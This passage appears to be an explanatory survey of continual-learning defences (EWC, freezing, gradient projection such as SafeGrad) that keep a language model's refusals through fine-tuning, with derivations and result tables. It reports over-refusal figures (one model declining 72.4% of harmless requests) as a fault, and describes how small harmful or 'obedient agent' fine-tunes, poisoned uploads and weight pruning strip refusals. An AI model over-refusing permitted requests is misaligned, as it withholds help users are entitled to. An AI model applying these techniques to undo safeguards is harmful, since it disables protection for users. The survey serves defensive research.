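# Continual-learning methods for keeping a language model's safety training through fine-tuning

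## Why does fine-tuning weaken refusals, and in what sense is that forgetting?

Developers train chat models like ChatGPT and Llama to decline harmful requests, such as a question about how to rob a bank, while still answering ordinary ones. This stage of training is called safety alignment. When somebody later trains the model further on a smaller dataset of their own (fine-tuning), its refusals tend to weaken, sometimes even when the new dataset contains nothing harmful. Researchers have likened this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an old ability while it learns a new one. The comparison lets them draw on methods from continual learning, an established field that studies how to train one model on a sequence of tasks without losing its ability to do the earlier ones.

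### How a model comes to refuse, and what fine-tuning changes

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, including harmful ones. Developers then align the model through further training. In instruction tuning, they train it on requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces answers, and training reinforces those preferred by human raters or by a second model that imitates them. Direct preference optimisation trains on pairs of better and worse answers, without the second model. The model learns to refuse from examples in which the good answer to a harmful request is a refusal.

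Fine-tuning continues the training on new pairs. Write θ for the weights of the aligned model, uᵢ for a request in the new dataset and aᵢ for the answer that goes with it. Fine-tuning looks for a change of weights Δθ that minimises

−Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ + Δθ),

which amounts to making the supplied answers as probable as possible. No term in this sum refers to refusals. If moving a weight helps the model solve a customer's maths problems, training will move it, whatever that weight was contributing elsewhere.

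Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Many experiments on refusals instead train far fewer numbers using low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, LoRA freezes W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx. The rank r is small, often 8 or 16. With d = k = 4,096 and r = 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers per matrix instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the aligned one when fine-tuning begins. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file that stores one customised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

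Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the original weights are frozen. The model's answers depend on the sum of those weights and a low-rank correction, and the correction is enough to change the answers.

### How researchers score refusals

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests to which the model gives a harmful answer, so a lower ASR is safer. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, for example, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) gave each model 240 requests from the public collection HarmBench and had a classifier label each answer as harmful or not. Other groups use different requests and judges, so an ASR of 10% may not mean the same thing in two papers, and comparisons within a paper are more reliable.

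A model that refuses every request gets a perfect ASR of zero, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model declines. They usually test this with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a Python process. A third measure, the task score, shows whether the fine-tuning worked, for instance through accuracy on maths problems or science questions.

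Attack success rate (ASR) needs to be read alongside over-refusal, the share of harmless requests a model declines. Before any fine-tuning, Mistral-7B-Instruct had an ASR of 52.1% and declined 13.0% of a hard set of harmless requests, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an ASR of 5.8% but declined 72.4% of the same set. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then fine-tuned both models on three harmless tasks in a row (code, German summaries, science questions), in all six possible orders. Llama's average ASR rose to 33.5%, while its over-refusal fell to 12.3%. It had become more likely to answer harmful and harmless requests alike, and ASR alone would miss the improvement for users with awkward-sounding but innocent questions.

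### The observation that started the field

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. The researchers wrote 330 harmful requests based on the companies' usage policies, 30 for each of 11 categories, and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5. The percentages below are the share of answers that received the worst rating before and after fine-tuning. An epoch is one pass through the data.

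| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8 → 88.8 | 0.3 → 50.0 |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8 → 91.8 | 0.3 → 80.0 |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples, 10 epochs | 0 → 87.3 | 0 → 68.2 |
| Alpaca (harmless), 1 epoch | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly (harmless), 1 epoch | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |

The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents. On Llama-2 it took five gradient steps, whereas the model's safety training had used thousands of examples or more. The "obedient agent" rows come from a subtler attack, whose examples all looked harmless but trained the model to present itself as an assistant that always obeys. None of the moderation tools the team tried flagged those examples.

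Fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, which are ordinary collections of instructions with helpful answers, weakened refusals even though nobody was attacking the model. These results led researchers to describe the loss as forgetting. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might be catastrophically forgetting its alignment, or that helpfulness and harmlessness might be in tension, so that more training in the first erodes the second. They did not decide between the two explanations. They also noticed that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals further.

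Both models are long out of date, but newer models show the same effect. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tunes of eight newer open models, with 8 to 32 billion weights, on harmless data. In 84 of them, harmful compliance (their version of ASR) rose by at least 10 percentage points. The effect depended a good deal on the dataset. Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 of its LoRA runs on the seven main models, by a median of 22 points, and Dolly did so in 18 of 21. School maths problems (GSM8K) and medical exam questions mostly didn't weaken refusals, though GSM8K raised compliance in one model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still refused the bank-robbery question after training on 1,600 GSM8K examples, but answered it with a numbered plan after the same number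 of Alpaca examples.

Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did, leaving models that complied with 41% to 84% of harmful requests. Repeating a run with a different random seed shifted the result by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26, so a small gain reported from a single run may be due to chance.

### Catastrophic forgetting

In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that a network learning one thing after another would forget only mildly, because the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on the earlier task. But Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen in 1989, and Roger Ratcliff in 1990, found in experiments that even a little training on new data wiped out much of the old learning, as *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic because people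 forget far less under similar conditions.

According to *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), a network forgets task A because training on task B changes the weights that mattered for task A. Let g_old and g_new be the gradients of the losses on tasks A and B. To first order, a gradient descent step of size η on task B changes the loss on task A by −η (g_old · g_new), a quantity that ordinary training does not check. Performance on task A improves if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, stays about the same if they are at right angles, and gets worse if they oppose each other.

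Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network can learn both tasks when training interleaves their examples, so forgetting is not due to a lack of capacity. Weights that serve both tasks exist, but sequential training fails to find them. This is encouraging for refusals because, at least where the new data are harmless, it should be possible for a model to solve the customer's maths problems and also decline to help with a robbery.

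The obstacle is the stability-plasticity trade-off. *FIRE* (2026) defines stability as the ability to preserve earlier knowledge when new data arrive and plasticity as the ability to adapt to new tasks. Freezing the weights preserves stability but sacrifices plasticity. An average over tasks can hide the difference completely, because a network that scores 0% on the old task and 100% on the new one has the same average as a network that scores 100% on the old task and 0% on the new one. In safety work, the second network would be a model that refuses perfectly but has learned nothing from the customer's data, which is one more reason to report both ASR and task score.

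### Refusal as the first of two tasks

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) set out the translation explicitly in *Unforgotten Safety*. Task 1 is safety alignment, on a dataset of harmful requests with refusals and of harmless requests with helpful answers. It produces the weights θ_safe. Task 2 is the customer's data. Let L_safe and L_user be the losses on the two datasets. Fine-tuning starts at θ_safe and looks for new weights θ* that make L_user(θ*) low while keeping

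L_safe(θ*) ≈ L_safe(θ_safe).

Standard fine-tuning pursues the first aim and ignores the second.

L_safe is only a proxy for what a provider cares about. It measures how probable the model finds a set of stored refusals, whereas ASR measures how the model responds to requests it has not seen. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead states the aim as a constraint that the weights stay inside a "safety basin", a connected region around the aligned weights where ASR remains below some threshold. The paper builds on earlier work that found these basins have sharp edges, where safety collapses abruptly rather than gradually. If that holds generally, a modest rise in L_safe could be harmless or could leave the weights just short of the edge.

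Continual learning offers three main kinds of remedy. Penalty methods add a term to the loss that grows as weights important for refusals move away from their aligned values. Projection methods remove the part of each update that would damage refusals, or confine updates to directions that should not affect them. Replay methods mix safety examples into the customer's data, so that the model continues to train on refusals while it learns the new task. These methods are more similar than they look, since *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (2023) observes that penalties and replay both correct the direction of the gradient.

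### Who holds the data and who runs the training

How much any of these remedies can do depends on the circumstances of the fine-tuning, and three settings recur in the experiments.

In the mildest case, the fine-tuning data are harmless and whoever runs the training wants the model to keep its refusals. The only problem in this case is forgetting, or something like it.

The next case is a fine-tuning service with partly poisoned data. A customer uploads examples and the provider trains its own model on them, so the customer can update the model without direct access to its weights (Stanford HAI, 2024). The provider chooses the loss, the learning rate and any safeguard, but does not control what customers upload. Researchers call the harmful share of the upload the poison ratio. At a ratio of 0.1, a dataset of 5,000 examples contains 500 that train the model to comply with harmful requests.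 These examples directly contradict task 1. The standard account of forgetting does not cover such contradictions, because it applies to tasks that one network could do together if it were trained on both sets of examples.

In the last setting, an outsider holds the weights because the developer released them or someone stole them. Stanford HAI argues that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones, and the ten-example attacks support this for an unprotected service. However, a provider can apply a continual-learning remedy, such as a penalty, a projection or a replay buffer, to every customer's fine-tuning, while an outsider who wants to remove the refusals controls the training and can leave the remedy out.

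### Where the translation is imperfect

A model that stops refusing has lost a habit of not using skills it had all along, which is different from losing a skill, as a network does when it forgets how to recognise handwritten digits. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) traced much of the effect of standard safety training to the first few tokens of the answer. If those tokens are an apology, the model goes on to refuse, but if they are the start of a numbered list, little later in the answer stops it from complying. This would explain why five gradient steps can be enough to undo the training. The effect may be concentrated in the first tokens because of how developers usually train models, rather than because of anything inherent in refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged order of training suppressed unsafe answers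 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100 as the standard method did.

After fine-tuning, the model still seems to register which requests are harmful. Cao and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the internal states of each aligned model, then applied it unchanged to that model's fine-tuned versions. The classifiers still separated the harmful test requests from the harmless ones almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. This shows that the information is present, though the model may not be using it. Even so, "forgetting" describes the behaviour well, since performance on the old task drops, but describes the underlying knowledge rather badly. It remains unclear whether fine-tuning erases the refusal or only overrides it.

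Preserving task 1 also preserves its faults. A method that kept both models unchanged would leave Mistral-7B-Instruct with an attack success rate of 52.1% and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its needless refusals.

Replay needs old examples, as do most methods of finding which weights or directions matter for safety. A company that fine-tunes its own model has the original safety data, but people who work with someone else's model, including most academic researchers, often do not. Alssum and colleagues took unaligned models and aligned them on 10,000 public examples, so they knew what task 1 contained. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept the vendors' chat models and filled their replay buffer from a public dataset, WildJailbreak. Bach and colleagues use no safety data and instead drop the customer examples with the largest gradients. *GR-SAP* (2026) generates substitute examples with the aligned model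 itself, but these can reproduce the faults of task 1. Llama 3 agreed to some of the harmful requests it had generated, so the method needs a separate guardrail model to catch those answers before they become training data.

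## Can refusals be kept by penalising changes to the weights that matter for safety?

A penalty method needs the old safety examples only once, before fine-tuning starts, to estimate how much each weight contributes to refusals. The best-known method of this kind is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. EWC penalises moving a weight away from its old value, and the penalty is stronger for weights that matter more to the old task. Many settings of a large network's weights perform equally well, so the researchers expected to find one close to the old solution that solves the new task.

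### Deriving the penalty

EWC starts from Bayes' rule. Let D_safe be the safety data and D_user the customer's data. After safety alignment, the posterior p(θ | D_safe) describes how plausible each setting of the weights is in light of the safety data. This posterior then serves as the prior for fine-tuning:

log p(θ | D_safe, D_user) = log p(D_user | θ) + log p(θ | D_safe) + constant.

The term log p(D_user | θ) is the negative of the fine-tuning loss. All the information from the safety data is in log p(θ | D_safe), so a developer who could write that term down would no longer need the safety examples.

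Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a neural network, so EWC approximates it with a Gaussian centred on the aligned weights θ*. The logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic, which makes the cost of moving away ½(θ − θ*)ᵀF(θ − θ*). Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to small changes in its weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, F would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so EWC keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight. Fine-tuning then minimises

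L(θ) = L_user(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

The strength λ sets how much the old task counts against the new one, and researchers usually choose it by trial. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, defines each diagonal entry as

Fᵢ = E_x E_y [(∂ log p(y | x; θ) / ∂θᵢ)²], at θ = θ*.

The outer average is over requests x from the old data, and the inner average is over answers y, weighted by the probability the old model gives them. A weight gets a high value if slightly changing it would noticeably change the probabilities of those answers.

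In Kirkpatrick and colleagues' first test, a network learned a series of tasks. Each was to classify handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled into a different fixed order. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. An L2 penalty, which pulls every weight back towards its old value with equal strength, protected the old task much better but kept the network from learning the next one properly. With EWC, the network remembered the old tasks and learned the new ones. Loke, Quadri and colleagues replicated this in 2025, in a paper also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and found that EWC made learning new tasks slightly less efficient.

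EWC also worked better on language tasks than penalising changes to every weight equally. Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, took classifiers that check claims against Wikipedia and fine-tuned them on about 700 examples designed to correct a bias. For one of them, BERT, accuracy on the original task fell from 86.9% to 78.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, to 79.9% with the equal penalty and to 82.2% with EWC. EWC therefore prevented about two-fifths of the loss caused by ordinary fine-tuning, but accuracy on the new data was 2 points lower.

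Another of their tests looks more like the refusal problem. All the new examples had the same correct label, "contradiction", much as every request in a customer's dataset might get a helpful answer. A classifier fine-tuned on these examples learned to give that label every time, so its accuracy on the original task fell to just above chance. With a suitable λ, EWC reduced this drop, and the classifier still reached near-perfect accuracy on the new examples.

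### A worked example

Suppose two weights both equal 1 after safety training. One matters for refusals and has a Fisher value of 4. The other is nearly spare and has a Fisher value of 0.01. The customer's data pull both towards 3, with a loss of ½(θ − 3)² for each, and λ is 10. At the minimum of the total loss,

(θ − 3) + λF(θ − 1) = 0, so θ = (3 + λF) / (1 + λF).

The refusal weight settles at about 1.05 and the spare weight at about 2.82, so the refusal weight moves 2% of the way to 3 and the spare weight 91%. EWC is meant to produce this difference. The table shows what happens when the Fisher values shrink.

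| Fisher values (refusal, spare) | λ | Refusal weight | Spare weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0.01 | 10 | 1.05 | 2.82 |
| 0.04, 0.0001 | 10 | 2.43 | 3.00 |
| 0.04, 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1.05 | 2.82 |
| 0.04, 0.01 | 1,000 | 1.05 | 1.18 |

Dividing both values by 100 nearly removes the protection, but multiplying λ by 100 fully restores it. A larger λ can therefore compensate for small Fisher values. Thorne and Vlachos got their best results with λ = 10⁷, and van de Ven found that the best λ can vary by orders of magnitude depending on the formula used for F.

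The last row is more worrying because only the refusal weight's Fisher value has shrunk. A λ large enough to protect that weight also holds the spare weight at 1.18, so the model barely learns the new task.

### What a confident refusal does to the Fisher value

A model that has learned a task well tends to produce small Fisher values for it. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, derive this for the last layer of a classifier. The importance of a weight w_k that feeds the score z_k of option k is the average of

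(p_k − y_k)² (∂z_k/∂w_k)²,

where p_k is the model's probability for option k and y_k is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. When the model is right and almost certain, p_k − y_k is close to zero for every option, and the weights behind the decision look unimportant. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) describes an extreme case outside language. With Fisher values computed after training had converged, the EWC penalty was about one ten-thousandth of the data loss and had no effect. The researchers instead computed the values at epoch 10, while the gradients were still sizeable.

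Neither paper studied refusals, so what follows is an inference. If a model refuses with probability p and otherwise complies, the Fisher information for the score behind that choice is p(1 − p). This falls from 0.09 at p = 0.9 to about 0.001 at p = 0.999, a factor of about 90, which is close to the hundredfold division in the table. Many implementations use an "empirical" version that takes less computation because it uses only the answer in the dataset. That version gives (1 − p)², which falls ten-thousandfold over the same range.

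A larger λ would make up for the smaller Fisher values only if they all fell by the same proportion, and they probably don't. Half of the safety data of Alssum and colleagues, for example, consists of harmless requests with helpful answers, and the model is much less certain of the wording of a helpful answer than of a well-trained refusal. An even choice between two words contributes p(1 − p) = 0.25, which is 250 times as much as the confident refusal. When the Fisher values are averaged over such data, the strongest penalties could fall on weights that matter for ordinary prose, as in the table's last row. This calculation leaves out how strongly each weight affects the score, and a weight with a very large effect could still stand out.

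This would fit the mixed results that Alssum and colleagues report for EWC. After maths fine-tuning, ASR was 44.8% with EWC and 66.0% without it, but EWC cut the code score from 20.7% to 8.5%. A poorly chosen λ could also explain these results.

Liu and Chang propose a simple fix, which is to reverse the sign of every score while computing importance. An option with probability 0.999 in a two-way choice then counts as 0.001. Its importance factor becomes (1 − 0.001)², or nearly 1, so confident decisions get the most protection. This improved on ordinary EWC in image classification and in instruction tuning with images. Whether it helps with refusals is an open question, but it would be easy to try.

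### A small value is only reliable nearby

A low Fisher value for a confident refusal is reasonable for small changes to the weights, which do little harm at p = 0.999. But fine-tuning may change the weights a lot, and the low value can then be misleading.

According to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), if the aligned model is optimal on its safety task, the damage from fine-tuning equals the average KL divergence between the old and new models' answers to safety requests. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The Fisher penalty is the quadratic approximation to this damage near the weights the model had before fine-tuning.

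In the two-way choice, p = 0.999 corresponds to a score of about 6.9, and a score of 0 means that the model refuses half the time. For a move from 6.9 to 0, the quadratic approximation gives a KL divergence of about 0.02, whereas the true value is about 0.69. The penalty is therefore too small by a factor of nearly 30. This resembles the sharp edge of Bach and colleagues' "safety basin".

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a related fault in their own method, EWC. They trained a network on one Atari game and added random noise to its weights. Noise scaled to avoid the weights with high Fisher values did less harm than equal noise everywhere, which shows that the values help identify the weights that matter. But noise confined to directions that, by the Fisher estimate, should not affect the output did as much harm as the scaled noise. They concluded that EWC underestimates how much some weights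 matter. A single network trained with EWC learned several games in sequence but scored below ten networks trained separately, and they suggested this fault as one reason for the lower score.

### How the examples and the formula affect the estimate

Fisher values also depend on which requests go into the average. If a weight matters only for refusing requests about forged prescriptions, for example, and the safety data contain no such requests, EWC barely penalises changes to that weight. The method discards the old examples after measuring importance, so it can't correct an omission later.

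The number of examples seems to matter less than the formula. Van de Ven compared five ways of computing F on an image benchmark split into five tasks, with 30 runs of each and the best λ for each:

| Method | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No EWC | 69.5% |
| Exact, all old examples | 84.9% |
| Exact, 500 old examples | 84.6% |
| One sampled answer per example | 83.8% |
| Empirical (answer from the dataset) | 83.3% |
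| Empirical, gradients averaged in batches before squaring | 83.4% |

He recommends saving computation by using fewer examples rather than a cruder formula. That advice is hard to follow with a language model, because the exact formula needs a separate gradient for every possible answer, and there are tens of thousands of possible answers even for a single token.

Sampling is the obvious substitute, but it is unreliable when the model refuses confidently. If the model refuses 99.9% of the time, the Fisher value comes almost entirely from the rare cases in which it complies. A sample of 500 answers has about a 61% chance of containing no such case, and the estimate is then about a thousand times too small, even if the safety data is excellent.

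### Weights that act together

Using only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix F penalises changes to each weight separately. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the full penalty, (λ/2)(θ − θ*)ᵀF(θ − θ*), which also includes a term for every pair of weights, and notes that the diagonal is a common approximation.

Suppose a refusal depends on the sum of two weights. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the sum unchanged, so the full penalty is zero, but the diagonal penalty is positive because it counts each weight's change separately. Raising both by 1 increases the sum by 2, so the full penalty is proportional to 4, while the diagonal penalty is proportional to only 2.

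If N weights feed the same sum and all move slightly in the harmful direction, the diagonal penalty is N times too small. Fine-tuning is quite likely to produce such coordinated changes, especially with LoRA, whose low-rank updates move thousands of weights together. A larger λ can compensate, but it also penalises harmless combinations of changes more heavily.

### Two versions for language-model alignment

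AlignGuard-LoRA is a Fisher-based method designed specifically to preserve refusals. Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, split the LoRA correction ΔW into two parts. They take the directions in which the Fisher matrix is largest and call the part of the correction that lies along them alignment-critical, ΔW_A. The remainder, ΔW_T, is free to learn the task. The main safety penalty is

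λ_A ‖F^½ ΔW_A‖².

For instance, with Fisher values of 9 and 1, the penalty for a change (Δ₁, Δ₂) within the critical part is 9Δ₁² + Δ₂². Further terms stabilise the task part and discourage the two parts from changing the same weights.

To test it, the team built DriftCheck, a set of 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless one-line prompts. On a Llama 3 model, AlignGuard-LoRA reduced the loss of alignment by 50% in the best case compared with standard fine-tuning, and its average score on a set of language tasks stayed within a few points of full fine-tuning. The harmless prompts reveal little about over-refusal, because most are questions like "Who discovered penicillin?", which even a model that refuses far too often would answer.

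EWC computes F on the old task, but Das and colleagues describe theirs as the Fisher matrix of the task loss and say that its largest values mark the directions most relevant to the task. They then check on DriftCheck that movement along these directions harms refusals. A direction can matter for both the task and safety, but a penalty built this way isn't a direct test of whether Fisher values computed for safety can protect refusals. It may also slow learning in the directions that matter most for the new task. An ablation adds the terms one by one but reports task accuracy, so the Fisher term's contribution to safety is unclear. Das and colleagues also warn that the results are sensitive to the penalty strengths and that calculating F for large models takes a lot of compute.

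An earlier method avoided the Fisher calculation altogether. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Alignment Training for Large Language Models*, wanted Llama-2 models to learn from human preferences without losing their ability to follow instructions. They alternated between portions of the two datasets and estimated importance from how far the weights had already moved. For each block of weights i, they computed the mean squared change Cᵢ during training on the other objective and set

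Fᵢ = F_max · exp(Cᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Cⱼ).

This needs no extra gradients. A block that moved a long way also keeps its score however confident the model becomes, which would be an advantage for refusals. On the dialogue task, the 7-billion-weight model had a win rate, as judged by GPT-4, of 60.1% with the penalty and 54.8% without it.

It is less clear that the importance scores are responsible for the results. Fine-tuning usually changes weights by tiny amounts. If the weights in one block move by 0.01 and those in another by 0.001, the two exponentials differ by only about 0.01%. Unless the code rescales the changes, the method penalises changes to every block almost equally. The experiments also did not measure refusals. The closest measure was a human toxicity rating, on which a perfectly harmless answer scored 10. On the 13-billion-weight model, the full method scored 8.48, slightly worse than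 the 8.87 for standard two-stage training.

### Freezing the weights outright

In the worked example, θ approaches 1 as λF grows without limit. Freezing some weights and training the rest freely is therefore the same as giving the frozen weights an infinite penalty and the rest a penalty of zero.

Wang and colleagues compared penalising changes to the important weights with freezing those weights. The penalty did better in every pairing they report for the two model sizes. On summaries from the 7-billion-weight model trained with reinforcement learning, the win rate was 72.5% with the penalty and 64.8% with freezing. They think freezing leaves too few weights free to learn.

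Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran the more important experiment for refusals in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They scored every weight in Llama-2-7B-chat by |W · ∂L/∂W|, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. They did this once on harmful requests with refusals and once on ordinary instructions, then selected weights that scored highly on the first set but not on the second. Deleting weights chosen this way, fewer than 3% of the model's total, pushed the attack success rate (ASR) close to 100%, while average accuracy on six general tasks dropped from 58% but stayed above 50%.

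This result also weakens the inference about confident refusals. The score identified weights that refusals need, even though it depends on the gradient of the refusal loss, which should be small when the model is confident. Ranking weights on refusals alone, separately from ordinary text, may avoid much of the problem.

The team then froze the highest-ranked safety weights and fine-tuned the rest on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca. They call this a fine-tuning attack, although the examples were harmless. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on 100 harmful requests.

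| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.2% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped noticeably with 10 examples, but with 100, freezing two-thirds of the weights lowered ASR by only 5 points. The rates in the table are far above the 16.1% that Qi and colleagues measured on the same model after fine-tuning it for a full epoch on Alpaca. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since Wei and colleagues counted any answer without a recognisable refusal phrase as a successful attack. This should affect comparisons between rows less.

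Their explanation is that fine-tuning may create new pathways around the old safety mechanism. The example of the sum shows how this could happen. If a refusal depends on two weights together and one is frozen, training can still change the result by moving the other, so freezing a weight that is necessary for refusing may not be enough to keep the refusal. Better importance estimates would not solve this for a method that leaves the remaining weights free. EWC penalises changes to every weight with a nonzero Fisher value, at least weakly, so it can limit these new pathways, but the penalty has to be strong enough on weights that looked unimportant when the model was still refusing.

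## Does removing the part of the gradient that opposes safety work?

EWC estimates each weight's importance once, at the aligned weights, and the estimate can become inaccurate after fine-tuning has moved the weights far. With gradient surgery, the provider checks every update just before applying it. Each step needs two gradients, one from the customer's data and one from a few stored safety examples (the safety gradient). If following the customer's gradient would raise the safety loss, the provider removes the part that would raise it and applies the rest. This takes more computation per step, and the provider has to keep the safety examples available throughout fine-tuning.

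### From GEM to PCGrad

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, stored some examples from each old task and required that the loss on them never rise while the network learned a new task. Their method, GEM, lets the old loss fall, whereas EWC penalises moving an important weight even when the move would improve the old task.

GEM doesn't check the old loss directly. By the first-order formula for forgetting, a small step will not raise it as long as the new gradient g and the old task's gradient g_k satisfy g · g_k ≥ 0, provided the stored examples represent the old task well. When g fails this test, GEM replaces it with the closest vector g̃ that passes, by minimising

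½‖g − g̃‖² subject to g̃ · g_k ≥ 0 for every old task k.

In one test, a network learned 20 tasks in sequence, each with handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. After one pass through the data, average accuracy was 86% with GEM, 55% with EWC and 53% with plain training. GEM was slower than plain training because it computed a gradient for every old task at every step.

A-GEM, which Arslan Chaudhry and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses a single constraint on the average gradient of the stored examples, so its projection is a one-line formula. When refusing is the only old task, GEM and A-GEM are nearly the same.

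*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) applied the idea to training on several tasks at once. There is no old task to protect in this setting, so when two tasks' gradients conflict, its method, PCGrad, removes from each the part that opposes the other. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, and that its proof of convergence covers only two tasks with convex losses and a small enough step. The proof therefore doesn't apply to language models, whose losses are not convex.

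### SafeGrad's update

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, applied gradient surgery to a fine-tuning service whose customers may upload poisoned data. Let g_user be the gradient on the customer's data and g_safe the safety gradient. The two conflict when their cosine similarity is negative:

cos(g_user, g_safe) = (g_user · g_safe) / (‖g_user‖ ‖g_safe‖) < 0.

In that case SafeGrad projects the customer's gradient onto the plane at right angles to the safety gradient:

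g′_user = g_user − [(g_user · g_safe) / ‖g_safe‖²] g_safe.

If there is no conflict, g′_user = g_user. SafeGrad then adds the safety gradient with a weight ρ, normally 1, and takes a step of size η:

θ ← θ − η (g′_user + ρ g_safe).

GEM only stops the old loss from rising, whereas this last term actively trains the model on the safety examples.

Suppose a model has two weights, with g_user = (1, −2) and g_safe = (1, 1). Their product is −1, so they conflict. The squared length of g_safe is 2, and the projection gives

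g′_user = (1, −2) + ½ (1, 1) = (1.5, −1.5),

which is at right angles to (1, 1). With ρ = 1 the full update is (2.5, −0.5).

The same update results from leaving g_user alone and adding 1.5 times the safety gradient. In general, when the gradients conflict, projecting is equivalent to raising the weight on the safety gradient from ρ to

ρ + |cos(g_user, g_safe)| · ‖g_user‖ / ‖g_safe‖.

SafeGrad is therefore a form of replay whose weight rises automatically when the customer's gradient opposes the safety gradient. At a cosine of −0.16, the extra weight is 0.16 if the two gradients are equally long and 3.2 if the customer's gradient is 20 times as long.

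With a fixed weight ρ on the safety gradient, training can settle where the two gradients cancel (g_user = −ρ g_safe), and more poisoned data makes that point worse for safety. At the same point, SafeGrad removes g_user completely and keeps lowering the safety loss, which helps explain why projection might succeed where a fixed weight fails.

### Why the protection is only first-order

The projection relies on the loss being nearly linear over one step. Write H for the matrix of second derivatives of the safety loss, which describes its curvature. A step of size η along a vector v changes the safety loss by approximately

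−η (g_safe · v) + ½ η² vᵀHv.

Projection makes the first term zero but leaves the second alone. Take v = (1.5, −1.5), whose squared length is 4.5, with a step of 0.1 and a curvature of 10 in every direction. The safety loss rises by

½ × 0.1² × 10 × 4.5 = 0.225,

even though the update is exactly orthogonal to the safety gradient. SafeGrad's added term helps, but in this example not enough. For the full update (2.5, −0.5), the first term is −0.2 and the second is 0.325, so the loss still rises by 0.125.

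Smaller steps reduce the problem because the curvature term shrinks with the square of the step size. At η = 0.01, the full update lowers the safety loss by about 0.017.

The optimiser can also undo the projection. Yi and colleagues trained with AdamW, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight. On its first step, AdamW moves every weight by about the same amount, so (2.5, −0.5) becomes roughly proportional to (1, −1). That direction is neutral for safety to first order, so the benefit of adding the safety gradient is lost. Later steps average over past gradients and are harder to predict, but nothing keeps them orthogonal to the safety gradient.

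### SafeGrad's results

The main experiments used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google chat model, trained with LoRA for ten epochs on 1,000 customer examples. Most were film reviews from the SST2 dataset, to be labeled positive or negative, and the rest were harmful requests with compliant answers. The provider had 100 trusted safety examples.

Yi and colleagues first measured how strongly the two gradients conflicted:

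| Poison ratio | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

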